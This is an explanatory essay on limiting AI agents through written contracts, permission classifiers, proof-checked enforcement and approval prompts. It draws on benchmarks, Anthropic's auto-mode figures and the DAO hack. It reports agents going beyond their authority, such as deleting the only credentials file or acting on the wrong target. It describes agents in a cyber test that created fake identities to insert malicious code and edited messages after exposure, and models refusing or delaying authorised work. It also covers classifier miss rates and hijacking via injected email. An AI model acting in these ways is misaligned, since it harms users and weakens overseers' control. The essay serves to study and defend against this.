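*AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, found the same pattern with older models. GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with each defence tested than with none. The best result came from Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. It completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo and 53.4% on AgentDyn, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.9% to 9.0%.

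Planning in advance may be especially hard for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because each step depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that such plans kept up to 57% of performance with large commercial models, counting a task as successful if any of five attempts worked. A principal who needs every rebooking to work the first time would see less than that.

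These results support using fixed plans for routine jobs. A rebooking follows nearly the same steps each time, and the drafter can work out the exceptions beforehand. For a job like clearing an inbox, rules that can be tightened freely but loosened only with approval should cause fewer tasks to fail than a fixed plan would, because they can adapt to what the agent reads.

### A model that judges each action

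Some requests are ambiguous in ways that a list of tools and arguments cannot resolve. If a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", the agent might delete copies of the code on a shared server when the user meant only those on the laptop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this example and describes a language-model classifier that judges such actions for the coding agent Claude Code. Without the classifier, Claude Code asks the user before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93% of those prompts.

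The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards approval, or tool outputs, which could contain hostile text. Each call goes through a fast first pass that errs towards blocking. A slower second pass reasons about the calls that the first pass flags. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

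Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The full system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed nine of the 52 overeager actions (17%). The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are out of scope, and all 1,000 reach the classifier. On average, these rates give the following results.

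| | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions that run | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Legitimate actions blocked | 83 | 4 |

If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 20 actions with both passes is about 2% (0.83²⁰ ≈ 0.02). The miss rate is a rough estimate, because nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%, or two to six missed actions out of 20. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

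Whether three or four misses matter depends on what the actions can do. For edits that a developer can reverse, the second pass is worthwhile because it prevents about 80 needless interruptions. If one missed action could delete customer records, a fixed rule should limit deletion, and the principal might also accept the 83 interruptions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of shared code. A written contract might help a classifier most in these cases, because it states what the principal permitted instead of leaving the classifier to infer it from a conversation. An explicit description of an agent's purpose greatly improved the classifier that Copty and colleagues tested, but nobody has reported the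 same experiment with auto mode.

Auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the user's project without a classifier call, because reads change nothing and a developer can review edits in the project's version history. Tu and Tu cite outside testing in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope and the miss rate reached 81%. A principal whose contract forbids changes to the billing code would need a separate check on those files.

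#### People against the classifier

A dangerous action that auto mode misses counts against it only if a person approving each action would have caught it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so a person and the classifier working together would still have missed 110. Testers also tired, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

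The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be. Anthropic also sells the product it compared with human review. But the result agrees with the approval studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues.

In Anthropic's figures for ordinary use, users refuse only 3% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those plans were probably poor solutions, so the gap does not reflect attention to safety alone. Still, it suggests that people engage more with a statement of what an agent is about to do than with a stream of single commands, which is a reason to ask them to review a contract.

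Apollo Research, an independent AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, another independent tester, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with hidden instructions while auto mode was on, and none succeeded. This is little evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Anthropic states that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

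### A proof with every call

Ciliberto and colleagues require the agent to prove, before each call runs, that the contract's clauses will hold throughout the call, whatever answer comes back. The agent writes the proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and a small program checks each step. A system called the Airlock runs this checker and is the agent's only channel to the outside world. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so leaving that work to the agent keeps the trusted checker simple.

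The agent can still plan freely. If the Airlock rejects a proof, it returns an error message, and the agent can repair the proof or choose another action. A separate model can also write the proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author.

#### What the agent has to prove

Each tool comes with a model of everything that could happen during a call, including refusals, timeouts, half-finished work and changes that other people cause meanwhile. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the clauses, let v be what the agent can see, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i from state s could pass through state s′. The agent must prove that, for every s that looks like v and satisfies C,

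D(i, s, s′) holds for some s′, and D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′) for every s′

The first part requires the model to cover the call, and the second requires that no possible outcome breaks a clause. Without the first part, a call the model doesn't cover would pass automatically. The Airlock writes this statement itself, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.

If a family has committed 900 euros of a 2,000-euro budget, a request to book a room for up to 1,200 has two main outcomes. The hotel may refuse, which leaves the total at 900, or accept, which could raise it to 2,100. Because accepting could break the budget, there is no proof that the request stays within it. For a room at up to 1,100, simple arithmetic proves that both outcomes stay within the budget.

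#### The travel contract

The paper's main example is the family's contract with the travel agency for three nights and a visa. If x is the record of the work so far, its clauses are

x.spent ≤ 2,000 ∧ x.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ x.rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

They limit total commitments to 2,000 euros including fees, allow the passport to go only to the consulate, and require a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every hotel. An expert, here a language model whose prompt both sides fix at signing, rates the hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock holds the passport, and the agent never receives its contents.

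Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an agent that serves the agency's interests. It first tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove the third clause. It requests a rating and gets a 5. A second request returns the same 5 because the Airlock records the first verdict. The agent then finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books it for 900 euros.

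Later, the agent receives an email telling it to send the passport to another address. The agent tries to do so, but the Airlock blocks the call because the agent cannot prove the second clause. The Airlock does not need to recognise the email as an attack. The agent also claims its fee while the visa is pending, but the claim fails because the agent cannot prove that the goal is met. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the same claim succeeds and the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family.

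A rule-based enforcement point could produce the same session. Ciliberto and colleagues contrast their system with a rule that caps each night at 600 euros. That rule keeps the trip within 2,000 euros but forbids nights at 900, 500 and 500, which cost 1,900 in total. An ordinary program could allow those nights by checking the running total instead. Proofs have a greater advantage for clauses that no program can decide in general, or where nobody has worked out which calls are safe.

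#### Costs that continue between calls

The world changes while the agent prepares a proof, so the proof must remain valid for a set number of steps. During those steps, the control routine that closes the contract before its deadline can also intervene for other reasons.

In another of the paper's examples, an agent runs cloud computing jobs within a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000, the jobs cost up to 10 a minute, and stopping them can take 5 minutes. The contract sets aside the 50 that a shutdown might cost, so the agent must keep the bill from passing 950 while these jobs run. If the control routine waits 2 minutes between checks, it must stop the jobs once the bill passes 930, because another 20 could accrue before the next check. Such a reserve would prevent overruns like the one in Ye and Tan's experiment, provided the drafter knows the highest possible rate of spending.

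### What the theorems establish

By the compliance theorem, a contract's clauses hold at every instant from its start until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it offers. This is guaranteed if the checker accepts only true statements, the tool models include everything that can happen, the control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses and keeps it in such a state, and the Airlock runs as designed.

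According to the completion theorem, a contract like the family's has at most one of three outcomes. It never starts because the conditions for starting are missing, it ends with payment after a proof that the goal holds, or the control routine closes it and returns the fee, for instance because the consulate refused the visa. The theorem does not guarantee that the family gets its trip.

Both theorems concern the Airlock's records. The world-safety theorem extends the first theorem to what actually happens by also assuming fidelity and adequacy. Fidelity must hold throughout the contract, including while a call is running. Adequacy must hold in every situation that records satisfying the clauses could correctly describe. With corresponding assumptions about the goal, payment also implies that the family really has its rooms and visa.

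These results extend to every agent if we also assume isolation, meaning that the agent can affect the world, the records and any running tool only through calls that the Airlock runs. An agent that also had the family's card number could pay a hotel directly and push the family's spending past the limit without changing the ledger. The usual way to isolate an agent is to run it in a sandbox with no credentials and no network connection, except perhaps to the company that supplies its model. The parties can then examine the tools and services once, without examining the agent, and the results hold even if the agent is careless, hijacked or hostile.

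#### A hidden fee

The Airlock protects the budget with a ledger. Before each payment, it records the most that the payment could cost. Only then does it ask the payment provider for something like a single-use card with that amount as its limit. For each payment, the design relies on

amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount recorded

Total charges therefore cannot exceed the ledger total, which the clause keeps at or below 2,000 euros. A ledger updated only when receipts arrive would omit payments still under way.

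Suppose the agent books nights at 900, 500 and 500, so the ledger shows 1,900. The first hotel then adds a fee of 150, and the provider pays it even though the card's limit was 900. Every proof was correct, and the ledger still satisfies the clause, but it no longer matches the 2,050 the family has paid. Fidelity has failed because the provider accepted a charge above the limit, and a better proof from the agent could not have prevented that.

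The parties have to deal with this risk before they sign. They can choose a provider that refuses charges above the limit. If the provider allows charges up to 10% over the limit, the Airlock has to record 990, 550 and 550 for the same rooms. The total is 2,090, so the Airlock would refuse the last booking and the agent would have to find a cheaper room.

#### A missing clause

Adequacy can fail even if every record is accurate. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could book a flight to Lisbon for May and a hotel in Porto for June, with a valid proof for each booking. The provider's charges and the ledger would be correct, but the family could not use the trip.

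The sample contract has a similar gap. Its goal formula requires a hotel booking on each of the three nights, but none of the contract's clauses mentions a city, even though the family's request presumably names a destination. Three well-rated hotels in three different countries would therefore satisfy the formulas the Airlock enforces.

If the parties define safety precisely, they can prove that the clauses guarantee it. For the budget, the proof is the addition above. But as with the mistranslated fare cap, they cannot prove that the definition matches what the family had in mind. Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI assistants that would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for results that comply but are useless, such as the mismatched flight and hotel. A drafter can already do that search by hand by reviewing test cases, and the proposed assistants have not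 yet been evaluated.

### What is proved and what is untested

Ciliberto and colleagues have published a version of their theory in Lean, with computer-checked proofs, and code for the Airlock. The checked proofs are strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not that a particular hotel, payment provider or installation satisfies those assumptions. The paper reports no trial in which an AI agent did real work under such a contract, and the travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs.

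Its discussion of remaining risks shows how much depends on such a trial. No general procedure can decide every statement a contract might require an agent to prove, and an agent might find a proof too late to use it. Without a timely proof, the agent's work would stop, though the contract's clauses would still hold. Ready-made modules for common services such as payments could reduce many proofs to routine arithmetic, but someone must first build them and show that they describe the services correctly.

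Fixing the expert's model and prompt at signing makes its verdict predictable but does not make it accurate, and a hotel can tailor its description to get a favorable verdict from that model. The paper recommends testing the expert on borderline and adversarial examples, fixing what evidence it receives, and limiting repeat requests.

Some risks are not covered by the contract's clauses. If the agent's model runs on another company's computers, that company receives whatever the agent sees, even if the Airlock checks every call. A contract can also serve both parties and harm someone else. Reliable enforcement would make a harmful bargain or a threat more credible. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest extra approval or disclosure for certain contracts but leave open who should decide.

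They propose that the parties record each remaining assumption, who is responsible for it, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. For the hidden fee, the contract might make the payment provider responsible for its card limits and require it to refund the family from a reserve if a statement shows an overcharge. The refund would reduce the loss, but the spending limit would already have failed.

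The paper says a useful evaluation would measure whether contracts capture the intended task, how long proofs take to find and what the whole system costs compared with other safeguards. It would also count completed tasks alongside violations and refusals, so that a system could not succeed by rejecting everything. CaMeL's results on AgentDyn show why an evaluation needs to count completed tasks.

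A principal can use the ledger without waiting for those results. An ordinary rule-based enforcement point can record the most a payment could cost before making it, and refuse any payment that would take the total over the budget. This requires no proofs from the agent, but it depends just as much on the payment provider respecting each payment's recorded maximum.

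## What agents do where the contract is silent

A ledger can stop an agent from overspending, but it doesn't help with questions the contract doesn't address. If the contract denies everything it does not permit, some of these questions go back to the principal. Others arise within what it permits. An agent that may delete files in a folder still has to work out which ones the user wants deleted, and any deletion there will pass the check. Four benchmarks from 2026 tested what agents do in such cases, mostly without an enforcement point to stop them.

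### With and without a statement of scope

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests coding agents on ordinary requests that involve no attacker. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, .env.old, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four products in the study deleted the credentials.

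The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. It includes only scenarios that a scripted reckless agent handled worse than a scripted cautious one, so the rates do not measure how often everyday requests go wrong.

For a separate set of 76 scenarios, the researchers wrote each request in two versions. The only difference was a block of text stating what the user had consented to. The table shows how often Claude Code went out of scope with three underlying models.

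| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The statement helped all three models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The scenarios were hand-picked, and two sets of MiniMax runs without the statement had rates of 6.6% and 21.1%. In the main benchmark, where the style of the request and several other features also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

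### Unclear targets

When a user asks an agent to remove "the stale config," several files may fit that description. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how much such vagueness matters using UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 operations tasks such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each task comes in 32 versions that differ only in how clearly the user states the action, how precisely the user identifies the target, and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one.

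Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents acted on the wrong target or did too much in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. They did so in only 27% to 46% of all runs, because they often stopped without acting. The next table shows how often they did the right thing and nothing more, counting only the runs in which they acted.

| What varied | Clearest or most contained version | Vaguest or most widely shared version |
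|---|---|---|
| The action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| The target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| The reach of a mistake | 42.4% | 43.0% |

The agents could often work out a vaguely worded action when it had only one possible target, but when there were several, they tended to pick a plausible one and proceed. Wang and colleagues found that having a model state its intent before each step did not resolve ambiguous references. The easiest remedy is to name the exact object in the contract, or to require the agent to list the candidates and ask which one is meant.

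The last row is more worrying for a principal who counts on an agent to take more care when a mistake would be serious. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. The two versions differed only in wording, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may be more careful. But a drafter can't assume this and should write the extra caution into the contract, for instance by requiring approval for any change to a live system.

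Naming the target is also less effective when the agent acts by changing shared settings. The agents exceeded the necessary scope in 77% of all runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, 60% on deployment and traffic tasks, and between 14% and 38% on the other kinds of task. An agent that edits a routing rule to fix one service may redirect traffic for others, so the contract has to limit what else may change.

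### Overstepping under ordinary pressure

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Each task has a list of actions that exceed the agent's authority, which is used for scoring. A simulated user answers questions but doesn't volunteer where the boundary lies.

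Four models, each run at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, acted outside their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate for individual combinations of model, effort level and program ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. These figures cover only the listed actions, so they exclude any other overreach.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Finishing the job also did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its authority, since 19.1% of completed runs included an out-of-authority action.

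One study used 87 pairs of tasks to compare hidden malicious instructions with pressures that arise in normal work. The agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the malicious instructions and 23.5% of runs with the ordinary pressures. A defence that only looks for hostile text would miss the cases with ordinary pressures.

### Judging and acting

Most tests of whether a model can tell when to ask the user describe a proposed action and have the model judge it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) used 156 short scenarios to check whether such judgements predict behaviour. For example, a user might ask the model to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the trash or deletes it permanently. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

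Ten models first judged the proposed actions. They then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and could always ask. Every model asked less often when it had to do the work.

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
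| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. For example, when acting, the model had to construct the action itself, and nothing in the task mentioned permission. Still, if a drafter tests a contract by asking a model what it would do, the model may describe more cautious behavior than the agent will show.

People also disagree about what a request allows. Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios and agreed unanimously on only 79. They split two to one on 70 and gave three different answers on the other seven. In one pair of scenarios, the user either asks the agent to move a meeting or asks only for a list of calendar conflicts, and the agent proposes to move the meeting both times. Across the 12 such pairs, the students voted to let the agent act 81% of the time when the user had asked for the action and 53% when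 the user had not. The difference was much larger for the models, whose rates of acting all fell by at least 78 percentage points. Three students do not represent users in general, but their split votes suggest that part of the problem is ambiguity in the requests, which no amount of training would let an agent resolve to every user's satisfaction.

The results were very different when Pochampally gave three models written policies that settled each case. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should act and cases where it should ask, ranged from 97.3% to 100%. In all six errors, a model asked an unnecessary question after reading details about a legal hold or review that were irrelevant under the rule. The models, given working tools, also made the right choice at all 17 decision points adapted from a retail customer-service benchmark.

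### Should a drafter just write more terms?

Qu and colleagues are cautious about relying on more explicit terms, because they think an agent that reads a statement of scope stops inferring boundaries and starts matching the text. If so, a principal can learn little from good behaviour under written terms about what the agent will do in a case the terms leave out.

The results on explicit rules do not decide between these views, because the written policy settled every case. Other evidence counts against the strongest version of the second view. With no rule to match, the models in Pochampally's study acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often when an action was irreversible. A crude keyword rule that Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the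 models' decisions changed in 22 to 34, so the models were doing more than spotting risky words. They were not equally sensitive to every factor, though, and whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to their decisions.

Removing the whole statement of scope, as Qu and colleagues did, shows that the statement matters. A better test of the two views would leave the statement in place and add a danger it doesn't mention. If the agent avoided that danger about as often as the ones the statement covers, that would suggest it understood the statement's purpose. If it did much worse, that would support the text-matching view.

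Until someone runs that test, the drafter has good reason to write down the answers the principal already has, starting with exact targets. The agent's near-perfect compliance with those terms is not good evidence that it will handle cases the contract doesn't cover well.

### Four ways to respond to a gap

Suppose the contract permits the agent to delete "files that nobody needs any more" from the five-file folder, and it does not mention credentials.

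| Response | What happens to .env.old | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent leaves the whole folder alone and reports the problem | The junk stays too |
| Ask | The agent deletes the junk and asks about the file | Someone has to be available and paying attention |
| Follow the literal text | The agent deletes the file if no program currently uses it | The drafter may never have considered such a file |
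| Treat the text as evidence of what the user meant | The agent keeps the file because the user was probably thinking of junk | The agent can guess wrongly, and no program can check the guess |

Stopping suits a job where delay does little harm. Literal compliance is predictable, and it is what the principal wants for a clear limit such as a spending cap. It works poorly for a vague phrase like "nobody needs", because an agent can follow one reasonable interpretation and still destroy the only copy of a password.

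### When asking is worth the interruption

How often an agent asks depends heavily on the design of the program around the model. Of the products Qu and colleagues tested, OpenHands pauses to ask before continuing. Its out-of-scope rates ranged from 0.2% to 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products on the same models. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%), although its results leave out runs that timed out. The products differ in other ways, so the pause may not explain the whole gap.

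Ji and colleagues found that one OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, but in only 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, another coding agent. They suspect the rate is higher in Codex because it makes asking an explicit option. Developers could easily try adding such an option.

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% when they did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, program, reasoning effort and task type. However, agents that are more careful on a given task may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user was also unusually helpful. Unlike the people in the approval studies, it answered every question and refused every proposal that exceeded the agent's authority.

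How reliably people refuse bad proposals affects how often an agent should ask. Let q be the chance that an action is unwanted, L the loss if it goes ahead, r the chance that the person catches it when asked, and c the cost of the interruption. If the agent would otherwise act, asking is worthwhile when

q × r × L > c

Suppose 2% of an agent's deletions are unwanted, each takes three hours to repair, and answering a question takes one minute. If the person catches every mistake, each question saves an average of 3.6 minutes of repair time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. At that rate, a question saves 1.6 minutes, which is still more than the minute it takes to answer. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, a question saves about 11 seconds, which is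 less than the time it takes to answer. Asking too often can therefore make questions less useful, because the person catches a smaller share of mistakes when the important questions come up.

Models also hold back when they do not need to. In Pochampally's judging test, they declined 19% to 29% of the actions that most of the students would have allowed. Pochampally cites two other studies in which models often refused or delayed authorised work.

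The wording of an agent's question also affects whether it goes on to act. In Pochampally's experiment, an agent that stopped to ask received a fixed approval and could continue. It then took the action in 117 of 120 cases when it had simply asked for permission, but in only 65 of 107 when its question offered alternatives, asked about timing or mixed a request for permission with a request for information. A contract can require the agent to name the action, the object and the consequence in a yes-or-no question, and to ask for missing facts separately.

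### Treating the contract as evidence

An agent that cannot ask may still be able to infer what the drafter would have wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) worked out a method for reward functions in *Inverse Reward Design*. Designers write a reward while picturing certain situations, so the reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations and weak evidence about anything else. The method assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they pictured:

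P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V(w̃, w, M̃))

Here w̃ is the written reward, w is what the designer actually wants, and M̃ is the set of situations the designer had in mind. V measures how good the resulting behaviour in M̃ would be according to w, and β measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of possible values for w from w̃. It then chooses a plan that does acceptably well even under the less favourable values.

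"Inverse Reward Design" uses a robot crossing simulated terrain as its main example. The robot's designer pictured grass and dirt but no lava, so the written reward carries no useful information about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive across lava if that is the shortest route. A robot that treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted remains uncertain about lava and tends to go around it.

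The same reasoning applies to the credentials file. Suppose that deleting a useless file is worth 1, deleting one that somebody needs is worth −100, and the agent initially believes there is a 10% chance that somebody needs this one. If the user was thinking only of folders of junk, they would have given the same permission whether or not somebody needed this file, so the agent's estimate stays at 10%. Deleting the file is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 on average, and the agent should keep it. If the user had this file in mind, a user who needed it would be very unlikely to have worded the permission that way, so the estimate falls to nearly zero and the agent can delete the file.

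To use this method, an agent needs to know which situations the drafter considered. The drafter can provide that information by attaching the test cases that the principal reviewed. The agent also has to recognise when a new situation differs in a way that matters, so it must already have some idea, for example, that a file of credentials might be valuable. An agent that treats every unfamiliar detail as a possible disaster will get little done.

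An agent that is allowed to infer what the principal "really" meant could talk itself into exceeding the contract's written terms. It is safer to let the agent treat such inferences as reasons to hold back or ask, but never as permission to do what the contract does not allow.

### Trained judgement

AI companies rely on training to fill many of these gaps. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make manipulation harder, but argues that they cannot anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. This is close to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument about implied terms.

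OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave, asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. The September 2025 version adds that an agent should work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause for approval. This scope resembles an intent contract, except that the model itself is responsible for staying within it.

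The argument for relying on an agent's judgement is strong where no rule could have covered the case. But the benchmark results show that current models apply judgement unreliably, and a security incident in July 2026 showed what agents can do when there are few other safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

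Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities to win over the project's maintainer, and edited its earlier messages after someone exposed the activity. A human reviewer rejected the code.

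The incident happened under unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents internet access, their task was to break into a simulated network, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an office assistant will overstep. But because those safeguards were off, it tested the models' own judgement fairly directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

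Ignorance of the boundary does not fully explain the failure. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. As in DelegationBench, a model's answer about what is acceptable was a poor guide to what it did.

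Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, because the agents used access they already had. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident the same summer. A contract is better suited to authority failures. AISI wanted its agents to find and use their own tools online. An enforcement point that let them download from listed sites, but not create accounts, contribute code or send messages, could have stopped the attack on the software project even if no one had foreseen it.

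The agent still has to use judgement when choosing among permitted actions. An enforcement point that allows deletions in the five-file folder will not distinguish junk from the only copy of a password unless someone has labelled the file, so the agent will sometimes delete the wrong one. The drafter can make that mistake easier to undo by giving the agent a tool that moves files to the trash instead of one that deletes them permanently.

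## Changing or ending a contract that turns out wrong

A trash folder makes a bad deletion easy to undo, but if the contract allowed the deletion, the agent can repeat the mistake until someone changes the terms. Investors in a fund called The DAO ran into this problem in 2016, when nobody had the power to change the fund's terms.

### The DAO

The DAO was a fund that ran as a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain. Its blockchain, Ethereum, is a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can alter it. More than 11,000 people put money into the fund and could vote on which projects it should support. According to Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*, they agreed to treat the code as the fund's terms, and the code prevailed over any conflicting explanation on the website.

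A member could leave by calling a function named "split", which moved the member's share into a new fund. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that an attacker called "split" again from inside a call that was still running. Suppose the attacker's share was 100 units. The fund began sending the 100 before reducing the attacker's balance, and the attacker's program then called "split" again. Because the balance still showed 100, the fund sent another 100, and this could repeat many times within a single transaction. The Airlock's ledger avoids this mistake by recording each payment before making it.

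The fund's investors had meant each member to withdraw one share, once. *If Rockefeller Were a Coder* (Reyes, 2019) reports that an attacker took $55 million of the fund's $168 million.

Someone claiming to be the DAO attacker argued in a message that the code was the contract, so anything it allowed was lawful. *The DAO Ethereum et une attaque*, a French account of the episode, considers this a bad-faith argument and notes that nobody had authenticated the message. But the argument follows from the terms the investors had accepted. Buterin (2016), in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, defines theft from a smart contract as a difference between what the code does and what people intended. By that definition, if the code had been the whole of the investors' intent, taking the money would not have been theft.

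#### The reversal

The attacker could not spend the money immediately, because the code locked every new fund for about four weeks. Buterin first announced a proposal to freeze the money without reversing any transactions. The community later considered a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that splits it in two if some users refuse to adopt it. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that the foundation could not decide alone.

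The fork took place on 20 July 2016. Buterin (2016) reports in *Hard Fork Completed* that it moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a contract from which investors could recover their money. That sum included the ether the attacker had taken and the ether rescuers had moved to safety. About 85% of miners, who run the computers that add new entries to the chain, followed the fork.

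Opponents complained that some influential supporters of the fork had money in The DAO and stood to gain (Fortune, 2016). Some users also feared that if a majority could reverse this transaction, political pressure could reverse others. They kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's holdings remained largely intact. In September, that chain was worth $119 million. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) explained that the foundation would focus on the new chain, citing a vote and other signs of support, but he did not oppose the existence of other chains.

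The fork restored what the investors had meant to keep. But they had also agreed that the code would prevail, and no rule settled who could override it or on what grounds. A majority could use the same power to override a contract that was working as its parties intended. An intent contract can avoid this dispute by naming in advance who may change it.

The rescue also depended on the four-week lock, which is why Buterin recommends waiting periods against theft. To prevent losses from faulty code, he suggests giving temporary contracts a date after which an owner may take any action on the contract's behalf. Investors would then have to trust the owner, who might be dishonest or impossible to reach. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) partly blames the programming language. It argues that a good language would let developers improve the security of a live contract and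 would rule out unrecoverable states.

### What flexibility is worth

A smart contract can be costly even if its code has no bugs. Sklaroff (2017) explains in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* that the parties can make only the changes they built in at the outset. In one example, a vendor delivers poor goods and wants to make amends by giving the customer 60 more days to pay. The two firms could just agree to this under an ordinary contract, but with a smart contract they must write a new one unless they planned for the extension.

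Ordinary contracts can also include what Kaplow calls standards, such as a sales agent's promise to make "commercially reasonable efforts". Even companies that promote smart contracts rely on such terms. When the blockchain companies Ripple and R3 sued each other in 2017, they disputed, among other things, whether R3 had met its obligation to negotiate in good faith. Sklaroff doubts anyone could express that obligation in code.

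The parties can also choose not to enforce a term. A supplier may overlook a late payment to keep a good customer, and the possibility of a lawsuit still discourages abuse. Sklaroff accepts that rigid terms can work well for routine deals with little uncertainty, or where checking performance would otherwise be expensive.

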